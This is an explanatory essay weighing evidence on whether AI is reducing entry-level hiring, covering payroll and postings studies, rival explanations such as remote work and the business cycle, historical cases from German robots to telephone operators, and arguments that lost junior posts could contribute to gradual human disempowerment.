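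Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a boom should bring exposed jobs back to where they started and no lower. That is reasonable, but the pace of the decline is harder for them to explain. Exposed jobs fell 13 points in about 29 months and 17 points in the next 43, which is roughly 5 points a year in both periods and shows no sign of speeding up after ChatGPT. Two separate causes could have produced this steady pace by coincidence, with the recovery of less exposed jobs driving the first period and AI the second, but AI would have had to take over just as the effect of the recovery ended.

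Job postings show a similar pattern. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, find little sign of a distinct fall in demand due to AI. They report on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), that postings for more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before 2022, showed no clear additional break afterwards and stopped diverging after 2023. They see the end of the divergence as at odds with gradual displacement by AI. But a steady shortfall in postings, like a single hiring cut, can keep shrinking the exposed workforce for years. The more serious problem for the AI explanation is that the divergence began before 2022.

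However, researchers using the same Lightcast postings disagree about when hiring shifted away from exposed jobs. Wang and colleagues find that it did so only after the third quarter of 2023, about when ChatGPT Enterprise launched.

A narrower version of this explanation is about technology companies, which overhired during the pandemic and then, in 2022, lost a US tax break that had let them deduct software development costs immediately. This can't be the main cause, because the payroll gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

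### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame the fall on working from home. Beginners learn from the people around them, and senior staff find it easier to supervise someone in the same room. In one study they cite, engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback, and young engineers gained the most from sitting nearby.

Lambert and Schindler treat a junior as an investment. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a junior to the firm is

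V_J = (y − w + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ)

Here y is what the junior adds to output, net of the senior time spent on supervision, w is the wage, and V_S is the value of a senior worker. Juniors become seniors at rate λ and leave at rate δ, and the firm discounts the future at rate r. Remote work lowers y because supervision takes longer, and it lowers λ because juniors learn more slowly.

Suppose a junior's output only just covers the wage, so that the junior's whole value to the firm lies in promotion, and suppose r is 5% and δ is 15%. If juniors take four years on average to become seniors, λ is 0.25 and a junior is worth 0.25/0.45, or 56%, of a senior. If remote work stretches this to five years, the figure falls to 50%. In the model, firms hire each type in proportion to its value when recruitment costs are equal, so the junior share of hires drops from 36% to 33%. A higher interest rate, r,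 also hurts beginners in particular in the model, because it reduces the value of a payoff that comes only after promotion.

The data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries the junior share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Lambert and Schindler measure remote-work exposure by how often an occupation's postings offered at least one day of remote work in 2021–22. Across 683 occupations, this measure has a rank correlation of 0.77 with AI exposure.

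AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predict the fall in junior hiring when considered alone. In the firm-level data, one standard deviation more AI exposure is associated with a drop of 1.59 percentage points in the junior share of hires, and one standard deviation more remote-work exposure with a drop of 1.88 points. When both are in the same regression, the remote-work estimate falls to 1.57 and the AI estimate to 0.45. Lambert and Schindler also look at firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021–22. The junior share at these firms later fell by about 1.0 to 1.3 points more than at firms with similar exposure to both remote work and AI.

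This is a serious challenge, but it rests on an uneven comparison. The remote-work measure records what employers offered, while the AI score reflects only what software could do. Lambert and Schindler show with simulations that random errors in the AI score would rarely lead them to credit remote work with AI's effect. That result does not cover systematic errors, and a score that puts chief executives in the same group as receptionists probably has some. Lambert and Schindler have no comparable data on which firms adopted AI, and they do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

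The payroll data also conflict with Lambert and Schindler's findings. The gap for young workers stays at 15 points after controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and it also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the results differ because they use payrolls and define juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and define juniors by the seniority of the job.

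The economist David Deming thinks that remote work and AI acted in sequence. In his Forked Lightning essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that remote work first made juniors harder to train and moved office tasks into tickets, shared documents and chat threads, which AI could then process. He cites evidence that firms that went remote in the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI. If he is right, Lambert and Schindler's result for remote-work firms may include some of AI's effect, and no regression that treats the two as competing causes will cleanly separate their effects.

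### A general shortage of openings

Rodgers and Kassens argue in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) that the business cycle is the main cause. They describe a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few others, so people with jobs are fairly safe while those looking for a first job struggle to find one. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo also holds this view, according to Fortune (2026). The slowdown followed an unusually strong job market. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 was 5.5% in spring 2023, the lowest in 54 years, and had reached 8.2% by December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

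Rodgers and Kassens try to measure the causes in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). They relate survey data on individuals to five conditions that vary by state and month, including job openings and postings that ask for AI skills. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of people aged 18 to 24 with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points, while the share barely changed for those aged 25 to 64. The drop in openings explains most of the fall among the young, and growing demand for AI skills explains about 45%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because other factors raised young people's employment.

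The 45% measures what happens to young people where more employers ask for AI skills, which Rodgers and Kassens interpret as a higher bar for entry. It is not an estimate of how many jobs AI has replaced. If a firm stops recruiting juniors because of AI, openings fall, and the method behind the openings figure counts that loss as part of the business cycle.

Some of the model's results are also hard to believe. For recent graduates, it implies that the contraction of manufacturing raised the share employed by 2.2 points. All five factors together predict a fall of about 1.1 points, but the actual fall was 3.2.

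Anyone who attributes the fall to a general slowdown must also explain why young people in exposed jobs did worse than young people elsewhere. One possible reason is that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25 faster. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

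### Education

Controlling for the share of graduates roughly halves the payroll gap. With all the controls together, the gap is 8.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. That interval includes both zero and the full original gap.

Education could be a confounder. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Graduate hiring would then have fallen even without AI, and because graduate jobs tend to have high exposure scores, the fall would look like an effect of AI. In that case the lower estimate would be better.

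AI's effect on hiring could also operate through education. If AI replaces codified knowledge first, a degree partly measures how much of a beginner's knowledge AI can supply. Suppose AI had reduced junior hiring equally in every graduate occupation and nowhere else. The share of graduates would then predict the losses perfectly, the exposure score would add nothing, and a researcher who controlled for education would conclude that AI had no effect. In that case, the higher estimate would be better.

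The regression can't separate these two explanations, and there are few close comparisons in the data, since no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates. Splitting the occupations by share of graduates helps a little. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and a gap is visible up to age 30. Poorly prepared graduates can't account for that pattern. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers declined overall and AI exposure made much less difference. This fits the confounder explanation better, although it would also be likely if AI affects most graduate work and the exposure scores rank graduate jobs badly.

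### Adoption without fewer juniors

Data on which employers use AI should help, but they conflict. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) provide the best evidence against the AI explanation. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as accountancy, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official records of jobs, pay and hours up to December 2024.

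Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. The two groups also did not differ in total employment or in the mix of people joining and leaving, even where employers provided their own chatbot and training. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest changes.

This contradicts Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell by around 9% at American adopters. The two studies define adoption very differently, which may explain much of the conflict. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters advertised for people to build AI into the firm's work. A Danish employer counts as encouraging use even if its staff only draft emails with a chatbot. Among Danish users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 40% of Danish workers whose employers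 did nothing to promote chatbots had still used them at work, which blurs the comparison between employers. The records also end before the agents of 2025, which can carry out longer tasks by themselves.

Firms that only expect to automate might also hold back on hiring, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. Junior jobs would then disappear at firms with and without AI, and comparing the two groups would show no difference. This would reconcile the Danish result with the AI explanation, but it would also make that explanation much harder to refute.

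Other research, by Baird and colleagues at LinkedIn and GitHub, links firms' adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more hiring of junior engineers. They tracked hiring and skills at tens of thousands of companies over six years, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with one of them. The finding is hard to interpret because a growing company has reasons both to recruit beginners and to buy them new tools.

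### What would separate the causes

An ideal study would compare firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to how many people they wanted to hire. Raymond and Dillon (2026) come close in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a study of 5,425 large companies that already used GitHub's main product for managing code. Each company had a contract review on a date set before Copilot launched, and GitHub's sales staff could use the review to offer Copilot. Companies with earlier reviews therefore tended to get Copilot sooner, whatever their hiring plans.

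A plain comparison in the same data shows software employment rising by 1.8% with adoption, much as Baird and colleagues' result would suggest. But adopters were already growing before they bought Copilot. The review dates give the opposite answer. Twelve months after a review, the share of companies with Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher because of it, and technical hiring was lower by 0.087 on a logarithmic scale. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect on a company that adopted because of it is

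−0.087 / 0.193 ≈ −0.45,

which is a fall of about 36% in technical hiring. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, while hiring of juniors who run systems and infrastructure did not change. Separations did not change detectably either.

This is better evidence of cause than any comparison of exposure scores, because there is no reason to expect a rise in interest rates or a move to remote work to follow the dates of GitHub contracts. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3% to 65%. The result also applies only to large companies whose decision depended on the review, and technical staff are about 12% of their workforce. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the company is unlikely to want to advertise a finding that Copilot reduces hiring.

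Outside software, the most useful evidence is still the link between young workers' losses and the use of Claude to automate tasks. Neither expensive credit nor a general hiring freeze would explain that link. Remote work might, if Deming is right that it broke office work into pieces that are easy to hand over. The concentration of losses among the young is less useful evidence, since remote work would also hurt beginners most.

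The next upturn in hiring should be more informative. If interest rates or general caution are to blame, young people in exposed jobs should share in the recovery. If hiring picks up for young social workers and therapists but not for junior accountants, weak demand for graduates in general would explain it poorly. Remote work could still explain the difference, unless hiring also stayed low for bank tellers and receptionists, or at firms that had brought their staff back to the office.

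## The view that economies absorb new machines by hiring fewer entrants

Even if AI is reducing junior hiring, that may not be unusual. On this view, economies have usually absorbed new machines by hiring fewer beginners in the affected work, which is gentler than laying off experienced workers. A 20-year-old who never becomes a machinist can train for something else, whereas a 50-year-old machinist who loses a job also loses the value of skills that took decades to build.

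The view is that employers cut hiring before they cut existing jobs, and that the young people they don't hire find other work. Sometimes only one of these claims holds. Studies of factory robots, routine jobs, declining occupations and telephone exchanges give evidence on both.

### Industrial robots in Germany

German factories automated early, and by 2014 the country had 7.6 industrial robots per thousand workers, compared with 1.6 in the United States, according to the working paper *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017). The later journal article, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), uses social security records to compare 402 counties between 1994 and 2014.

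Nobody counts robots by county, so Dauth and colleagues predict the increase from each county's industries:

predicted new robots per worker = Σ (industry's share of the county's jobs × new robots per worker in that industry nationally)

Car makers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over the period. A county with a tenth of its jobs in car plants, and none in other industries that use robots, would therefore have a predicted increase of at least 10 robots per thousand workers, compared with 4.6 for the average county.

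German firms may also have bought robots because their orders were booming, which would hide any job losses the robots caused. Dauth and colleagues therefore use only the part of the increase in robots that tracks adoption in the same industries in seven other European countries. They also control for each county's broad mix of industries, the make-up of its workforce, foreign trade and investment in computers.

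They find that each additional robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs and added about 2.0 jobs in the rest of the local economy. The net effect on employment is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security.

The working paper estimated a loss of two jobs per robot and 275,000 in all, almost 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment. The article does not repeat the total, which would be closer to 230,000 at 1.7 jobs per robot. Even that figure is doubtful, because comparing counties shows only how exposed places did relative to others, not what happened nationally.

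The estimates are also less precise than they appear. Counties with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together, so the 402 counties provide less independent information than 402 unrelated counties would. With standard errors that allow for this, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in services is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The manufacturing loss also shrinks by about 70%, to well within the margin of error, when Dauth and colleagues end the comparison in 2007.

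### Who lost the German factory jobs

The table shows which workers account for the loss of manufacturing jobs. Each figure is the effect of one more robot per thousand workers on the factory jobs a group held in 2014, as a percentage of the county's manufacturing employment in 1994. Strong-union counties are those in regions where union membership was above the median in 1993.

| Group | All counties | Strong unions | Weak unions |
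|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers still at their 1994 plant | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Factory workers who had moved to another plant | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| People in other sectors, in other regions or without a job in 1994 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Robots made existing workers more likely to stay at their original plant. About three quarters of this extra employment was in a different occupation from the one they held in 1994, and the new occupations tended to involve less routine work and pay more. Workers who left had more trouble finding work at another factory, so existing workers as a group still held slightly fewer manufacturing jobs.

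The working paper attributed the manufacturing loss "solely" to fewer jobs for young entrants. In the article, people who started work after 1994 account for 53% of the loss. That share is weak evidence by itself that employers adjusted through hiring. If careers last 45 years, people who started work in the past 20 years make up 44% of any workforce, so a loss spread evenly over all ages would produce a similar share by 2014. The stronger evidence is that incumbents stayed longer at their own plants.

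Robots increased retention about twice as much in German counties where unions were strong, and incumbents there lost almost no factory jobs overall, much as Huetsch's theory of unions and automation predicts. He also expects strong unions to make things worse for entrants, but entrants lost about three times as many factory jobs where unions were weak. Entrants' share of the total loss was similar in both sets of counties. These estimates are imprecise and the counties may differ in other ways, but they give little support to the idea that German unions protected incumbents at the expense of the young.

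The article finds that incumbents' average earnings hardly changed, whereas the working paper had reported that they accepted lower wages in return for job security. Machine operators in industries with heavy robot use did worse, losing about 41% of one year's pay over two decades relative to operators in industries with light use, or roughly 2% a year.

Entrants seem to have found jobs in services. In exposed counties, the share of workers under 30 with a degree rose more, and the share with an apprenticeship fell. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have gained in the long run. They cannot test this by following the people who missed out on factory jobs, because no record shows which service workers would otherwise have taken one.

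### Routine jobs in the United States

Routine jobs consist of tasks that follow set procedures, such as operating a machine or filing documents. These jobs began to disappear from American factories around 1980 and from offices around 1990. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) measures the decline using the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey on work. The share of people aged 16 to 75 in routine jobs fell from a peak of 36.1% to 27.0% at the end of 2012.

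Cortes and colleagues sort people into ten groups by whether they have a job and what kind of work they do or last did. They then calculate how likely a person in each group is to move to each of the others within a month. These probabilities are enough to reconstruct the rise and fall of routine work. To find out which moves between groups mattered, they repeat the reconstruction with some probabilities held at their pre-decline levels.

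| Flow held at its earlier level | Share of decline avoided by early 2007 | Share of decline avoided by end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| From unemployment into routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| From outside the labour force into routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| From routine jobs out of the labour force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

In a summary for VoxEU, the same economists conclude that changes in quits and dismissals explain very little of the decline in routine employment. The chance of moving into routine work fell most for people aged 16 to 34. Ageing and rising education explain little of this drop, since people of the same age and education also became less likely to take routine jobs.

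This supports the claim that hiring adjusts first, but mostly for the years after the 2007–09 recession. Before then, all three flows together explain only a third of the decline. Some of the rest may come from people moving directly between routine and other jobs. The analysis leaves out these moves because the survey changed how it recorded them in 1994.

Reduced hiring also hurt experienced workers. About half of the effect of lower hiring from unemployment comes from former routine workers who could not get back into a routine job. For unemployed people whose last job was routine manual work, such as factory or construction work, the monthly chance of returning to such work fell from 23% in the late 1970s to 14% after the recession. Employers only had to rehire fewer of the people who lose jobs in any year, without dismissing more people than before. Many of those people are experienced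 workers, and failing to rehire them is harder to call humane than an adjustment in which school-leavers choose a different trade.

Unemployed workers from routine office jobs, who were more often women and better educated, increasingly moved up into professional and managerial jobs. Those from routine factory jobs moved into clerical jobs, which were also in decline, or into low-paid work such as food preparation and home care. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *Disappearing routine jobs*, find that a small set of demographic groups accounts for most of the decline in routine work. These groups also account for a substantial part of the rise in low-wage manual work and in the number of people without jobs, so it is only partly true that these American workers found other work.

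### Declining occupations in Sweden

A slow decline could still hurt the people already in an occupation, if their pay stagnates or they eventually lose their jobs. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin et al., 2023) looks for such losses in Swedish records from 1986 to 2013, comparing workers whose occupations later shrank with similar workers in other occupations. Occupational decline cost the average worker 2–5% of total earnings over those years. The lowest earners in each occupation lost more, up to 8–11%.

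Mass layoffs do far more damage. In a study of Pennsylvania in the 1980s, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost about 25% of their yearly earnings, even in the long run. Edin and colleagues think the Swedish losses were smaller because the decline was gradual, so much of it could happen through retirement and reduced entry, and people who wanted to leave had time to find another job first.

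The comparison exaggerates the benefit of a slow decline, because the Pennsylvania figure covers only people who lost their jobs, while the Swedish average includes many who kept theirs. The Swedish study also leaves out young people who would have entered the shrinking occupations, because it follows only workers who were already in them. It is good evidence that attrition does little harm to existing workers, but the view also depends on what happens to the would-be entrants.

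### Telephone operators

American telephone operators are the main exception to the rule that new machines reduce hiring first. Before dial telephones, an operator connected each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was among the most common jobs for young women, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the largest employer in the country. Between 1920 and 1940, exchanges serving more than half the network switched to mechanical equipment, one city at a time.

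*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates these switches from company archives and local newspapers, then uses census records to compare changes in cities that switched with changes in cities that did not. It concentrates on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Because so many young women passed through the job, this may have closed off an entry-level post for as much as 10–15% of the generation most affected.

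To see what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the census ten years later, when many had married and changed their names. They used family trees built by users of a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators. They compared these operators with working women from the same neighbourhoods who were similar in age, background and family situation.

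Existing operators suffered most. In cities that had mechanised, former operators were less likely to be working a decade later, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while older women in particular tended to stop working.

This is surprising, because attrition should have been able to achieve almost all of the staff reduction. Operator turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to internal AT&T memos, and preparing an exchange for mechanisation took two to three years. Three years of such turnover with no hiring would leave 0.6³, or 22%, of the staff, which is about the share AT&T expected to need after mechanising a large city.

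Companies probably could not rely on turnover to shed operators because the technology arrived all at once. Callers needed a fully staffed switchboard until the changeover, which took a few minutes and made most of the operators unnecessary. Reducing staff in advance would have left calls unanswered. High average turnover also did not help the women who had planned to stay in one of the few jobs that could become a career for them.

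Most office software arrives more gradually than the dial telephone did, which gives firms time to shrink by not replacing people who leave. A system that could do the whole job from the day it was installed would be more like the dial telephone and would give firms less time to shrink this way.

### Where the next generation of women went

Later generations of young women fared better than the operators. Their employment rate didn't fall in cities that had mechanised, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Some of these jobs paid about as well as switchboard work and others paid less. The wage data are limited, but Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that young women's pay fell significantly overall.

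The employment rate is a weak test because operators made up only about 2% of employed women in this age group. Even if no other work had replaced the missing posts, total employment would have fallen by less than 2%. The growth in specific occupations that hired similar women is more convincing. In an earlier version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also report that job advertisements for these occupations increased after the switch.

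Dial telephones did little to raise productivity in other industries, so cheaper calls can't explain the growth in secretarial jobs. Most of that growth took place in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for young women's labor once telephone exchanges no longer needed it.

This did not happen everywhere. In cities that depended on manufacturing, and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand, the loss of operator jobs seems to have outweighed the growth in other work. Young women did well where office and restaurant employers wanted to expand.

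### Why some changes wait for a new generation

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) explains why an economy sometimes adjusts to a new technology through its existing workers and sometimes has to wait for new ones. In the theory, people choose their skills when young and find it hard to change them later. A new technology then raises demand for some kinds of work.

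If the growing work needs skills that many people already have, workers of all ages move into it and the economy adjusts quickly. If it needs very different skills, older workers stay where they are. Pay in the growing work rises, which encourages young people to train for it, and the economy then changes only as fast as new generations replace old ones. If careers last 40 years and no existing worker switches, moving a quarter of the workforce would take ten years, even if every entrant chose the new work.

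Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar compare the spread of computers since the 1980s with advances in manufacturing in the early twentieth century. Computers raised the demand for cognitive work, and young people moved into it much more than older people did. The adjustment to the manufacturing advances was faster and relied less on new generations of workers. Reduced entry into old occupations is most likely when existing workers can't easily do the new work, so even in theory it doesn't follow every technological change.

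The theory is more useful for predicting who moves into growing occupations than who loses a job in a shrinking one. It leaves out the cost of dismissing workers, which gave German plants a reason to keep and retrain their staff. It also can't explain why a telephone exchange needed a full staff one day and a small one the next. But it suggests why the two generations of women fared so differently afterwards, since a girl still at school could learn typing before she looked for work.

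Young people adapted well to computers partly because they could learn the scarce skills through education. If generative AI mainly replaces codified knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, older workers would have the scarce skills, and young people would need junior jobs to learn them. The theory then implies that a new generation would not adapt more easily than the last.

### What finding other work depended on

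The historical record supports the first claim as a tendency. Employers in Germany and the United States adjusted largely through hiring, but mechanising the telephone network hit incumbent workers hardest. The second claim held on average for German entrants and for young women after the dial telephone arrived, but it held less well for Americans who would once have done routine manual work. In each case it depended on growth elsewhere.

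In Germany, that growth may have come mainly from one industry. Dauth and colleagues find that robots in car plants and robots elsewhere have similar effects on factory jobs. But a robot in a car plant was associated with about ten times as much job growth outside manufacturing as a robot in another industry, for which the estimate is close to zero. The difference is imprecisely estimated, but it would make sense if robots helped car makers sell more abroad and the companies spent some of the proceeds on local services. Automation that cut costs without raising sales much would create less work for the people who weren't hired because of it.

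The other requirement was that the technology left most alternatives alone. Suppose a share s of entry-level jobs is exposed to a technology that removes a fraction d of them. To keep total employment steady, the remaining jobs must grow by

sd / (1 − s)

For telephone operators, s was about 0.02. With d at 0.65, the middle of the estimated range, other jobs for young women had to grow by only 1.3% to absorb the loss. A hypothetical technology that removed a fifth of posts across 40% of entry-level work would do much less damage to any one occupation, but the remaining jobs would have to grow by 13%, about ten times as much.

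Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that the dial telephone affected a small share of employment compared with software, robots or AI. They still think the case is informative because local economies coped with the abrupt loss of an occupation, and few occupations today are likely to disappear as abruptly. That is a fair answer to the worry about speed, but it doesn't address automation that affects many occupations at once. A woman who could not become an operator could become a typist because the dial telephone did not automate typing.

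Generative AI can draft letters, keep records and write code, so it affects many of the kinds of jobs that earlier entrants took instead. Young women who might have become telephone operators went into secretarial work. As German factories automated, business services, including IT, grew, and more young Germans went to university. A young accountant whom no firm will hire may already have a degree, and the most obvious alternatives are other office jobs exposed to AI.

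According to the ADP payroll data, growth in jobs less exposed to AI has so far made up for most of what young Americans have lost in more exposed ones. The data don't show whether a graduate who ends up in a warehouse or a care home stays there. This matters to the claim that this way of adjusting is humane, because a few years in such a job do a graduate much less harm than a whole career in one. People who think AI differs from all earlier technology expect it to spread to the less exposed jobs too. If it does, young people will need kinds of jobs that don't exist yet.

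## The view that missing entrants are a step towards disempowerment

On the historical view, the adjustment succeeds if the young people whom employers don't hire find decent work elsewhere. Some writers on AI risk think this overlooks a loss of power. Ordinary people have influence over companies and governments partly because those institutions can't run without their work. As AI takes over that work, people would lose some of that influence, even if they remained comfortably off. Fewer junior posts could be an early step towards that loss.

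Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the full argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It requires only that AI keeps improving and that people keep using it where it works better or costs less. It does not depend on a hostile machine seizing control or on a sudden jump in what AI can do.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the framework assumes institutions are responsive enough to correct their own mistakes. If they are less responsive than Kulveit and colleagues assume, the rest of the argument needs re-examination, including any remedy that relies on them. The objection is fair when applied to remedies, but it weakens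 the warning itself less, because the warning requires only that people have some influence to lose.

People steer institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because companies and governments depend on human labour and thought. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and in work, whoever wins the next election. A company that needs programmers has to offer terms they will accept. Nobody has to organise this implicit pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

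If AI does the work instead, the implicit pressure weakens. People's explicit control through spending weakens too, since most people pay for what they buy out of wages. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit goes further and says that institutions serve human interests mostly because humans are useful.

A lot depends on that "most". Rich countries look after pensioners and severely disabled people whose labour their economies don't need, which suggests that law, affection and votes matter a great deal. Kulveit could answer that those people live among workers, who vote for their care and pay for it. No country has yet had a population whose labour was mostly unnecessary, so there is no direct evidence of how it would be treated.

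States that depend on oil revenue are the nearest comparison. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do most jobs. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the revenue. Strong institutions may therefore outlast a government's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them, although Norway's government still relies on its people for labour and much of its tax income.

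Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a media company that earns money by keeping people scrolling could use AI to do so better than any human editor. Losses in one area would also deepen losses in others. Companies that no longer need many workers could spend part of their gains on lobbying, and the resulting laws could make it easier to replace more workers. If AI systems also produced most news and entertainment, people might find it harder to see what was happening or to agree on a response.

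The last step is from weak influence to permanent loss of influence, which would make disempowerment an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence), and treats the chance of permanent loss as a separate quantity. People could have little influence for decades and still recover it, as long as they kept some realistic way of doing so. Evidence that influence is falling is therefore not evidence that people can't regain it.

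### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 90 of every 100 units of spending. If the economy grows tenfold and people then direct 180 of its 1,000 units, they are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%. Companies then have more to gain from serving whatever directs the other 82%.

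In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities, because they have little to sell and AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) presents this version as a flowchart in which AI with general capabilities displaces human labour, people without viable jobs can't afford to live, and humans lose their autonomy. Chin thinks most safeguards would have to come late in this chain, because people largely want capable AI.

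Relative disempowerment is more relevant to unfilled posts than absolute disempowerment because it could begin during a boom. This also makes it hard to test. Rising incomes and high employment would be strong evidence against absolute disempowerment, but they are compatible with the early stages of relative disempowerment. Detecting it requires measuring influence directly, which economic statistics were not designed to do.

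### Anticipatory disinvestment

Kulveit and colleagues describe one mechanism, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, that could start before AI can replace anyone. People who expect automation stop investing in human skill, so students avoid long courses and firms spend less on training.

Some invented numbers show how this could close a junior post. A firm can spend $30,000 on training a beginner, who will afterwards bring in $10,000 a year more than the job costs. The value of the training to the firm is

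V = g / (r + δ + h)

where g is the yearly gain, r the rate at which the firm discounts the future, δ the chance each year that the worker leaves, and h the chance each year that AI makes the skill worthless. With r at 5%, δ at 15% and no threat from AI, the training is worth $50,000, so the firm hires the beginner. If managers put h at 20%, it is worth only $25,000, so they leave the post unfilled. The break-even point is an h of about 13%.

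Because the decision depends entirely on the forecast, the firm would leave the post unfilled even if AI never learned to do the job. After several years the firm would also be short of trained people, which would make AI look better by comparison and the forecast seem more accurate than it was. If managers stopped believing the forecast, training would be worthwhile again, but the missing cohorts would take years to replace.

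This resembles Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, except that firms here fear wasted training rather than severance costs. The fall in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI is consistent with either effect but doesn't prove that either is occurring.

### Where unfilled posts come in

Kulveit and colleagues write about human labour as a whole, and their premises apply equally whether employers lay people off or leave posts unfilled. Drago and Laine add the argument about hiring. They describe a large office employer as a pyramid with many juniors at the bottom. When AI agents can do junior work cheaply, the employer can ignore the agents, dismiss the juniors or stop recruiting new ones. Drago and Laine expect most employers to stop recruiting, and they expect the same thing to happen one layer up as AI improves. Their final stage is a company with no human staff, which they admit is speculative.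 They also say that obstacles such as regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process.

On this view, no one decides to remove humans from the economy. A bank that leaves an analyst's post empty saves a salary, while any loss of human influence falls on society at large. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, reaches a similar conclusion about skills. In his model, competition leads firms to automate beginners' tasks more than is best for society, because younger workers then learn less of what they could only have learned on the job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies the same reasoning to decisions. Each transfer of a decision to an automated system may be reasonable, but together the transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions.

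Unfilled posts also leave few people with a clear complaint. A dismissed worker knows who made the decision and has colleagues who saw it happen, but a graduate who sends 200 applications can't tell which employers would have hired more people a few years earlier.

Unfilled posts may eventually give way to layoffs. Drago and Laine expect a recession or a bad set of results to trigger them, along with growing public resentment. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms combine people and machines, also describes how a calm period can end suddenly. The human share can fall smoothly as AI improves if people and machines work together in the same firm. But if some firms use only people and others only machines, the human firms can survive unharmed until machine production becomes cheaper, then all disappear at once. Suppose a report costs $100 to produce in a human firm and $120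 in a machine firm, and the machine cost falls by $10 a year. The human firms are safe for two years and can't compete in the third.

An economy could go through attrition first and mass closures afterwards. The closures would give many people a reason to protest. Attrition would lead to permanent disempowerment only if people lost so much influence during it that they couldn't respond effectively once the job losses became obvious.

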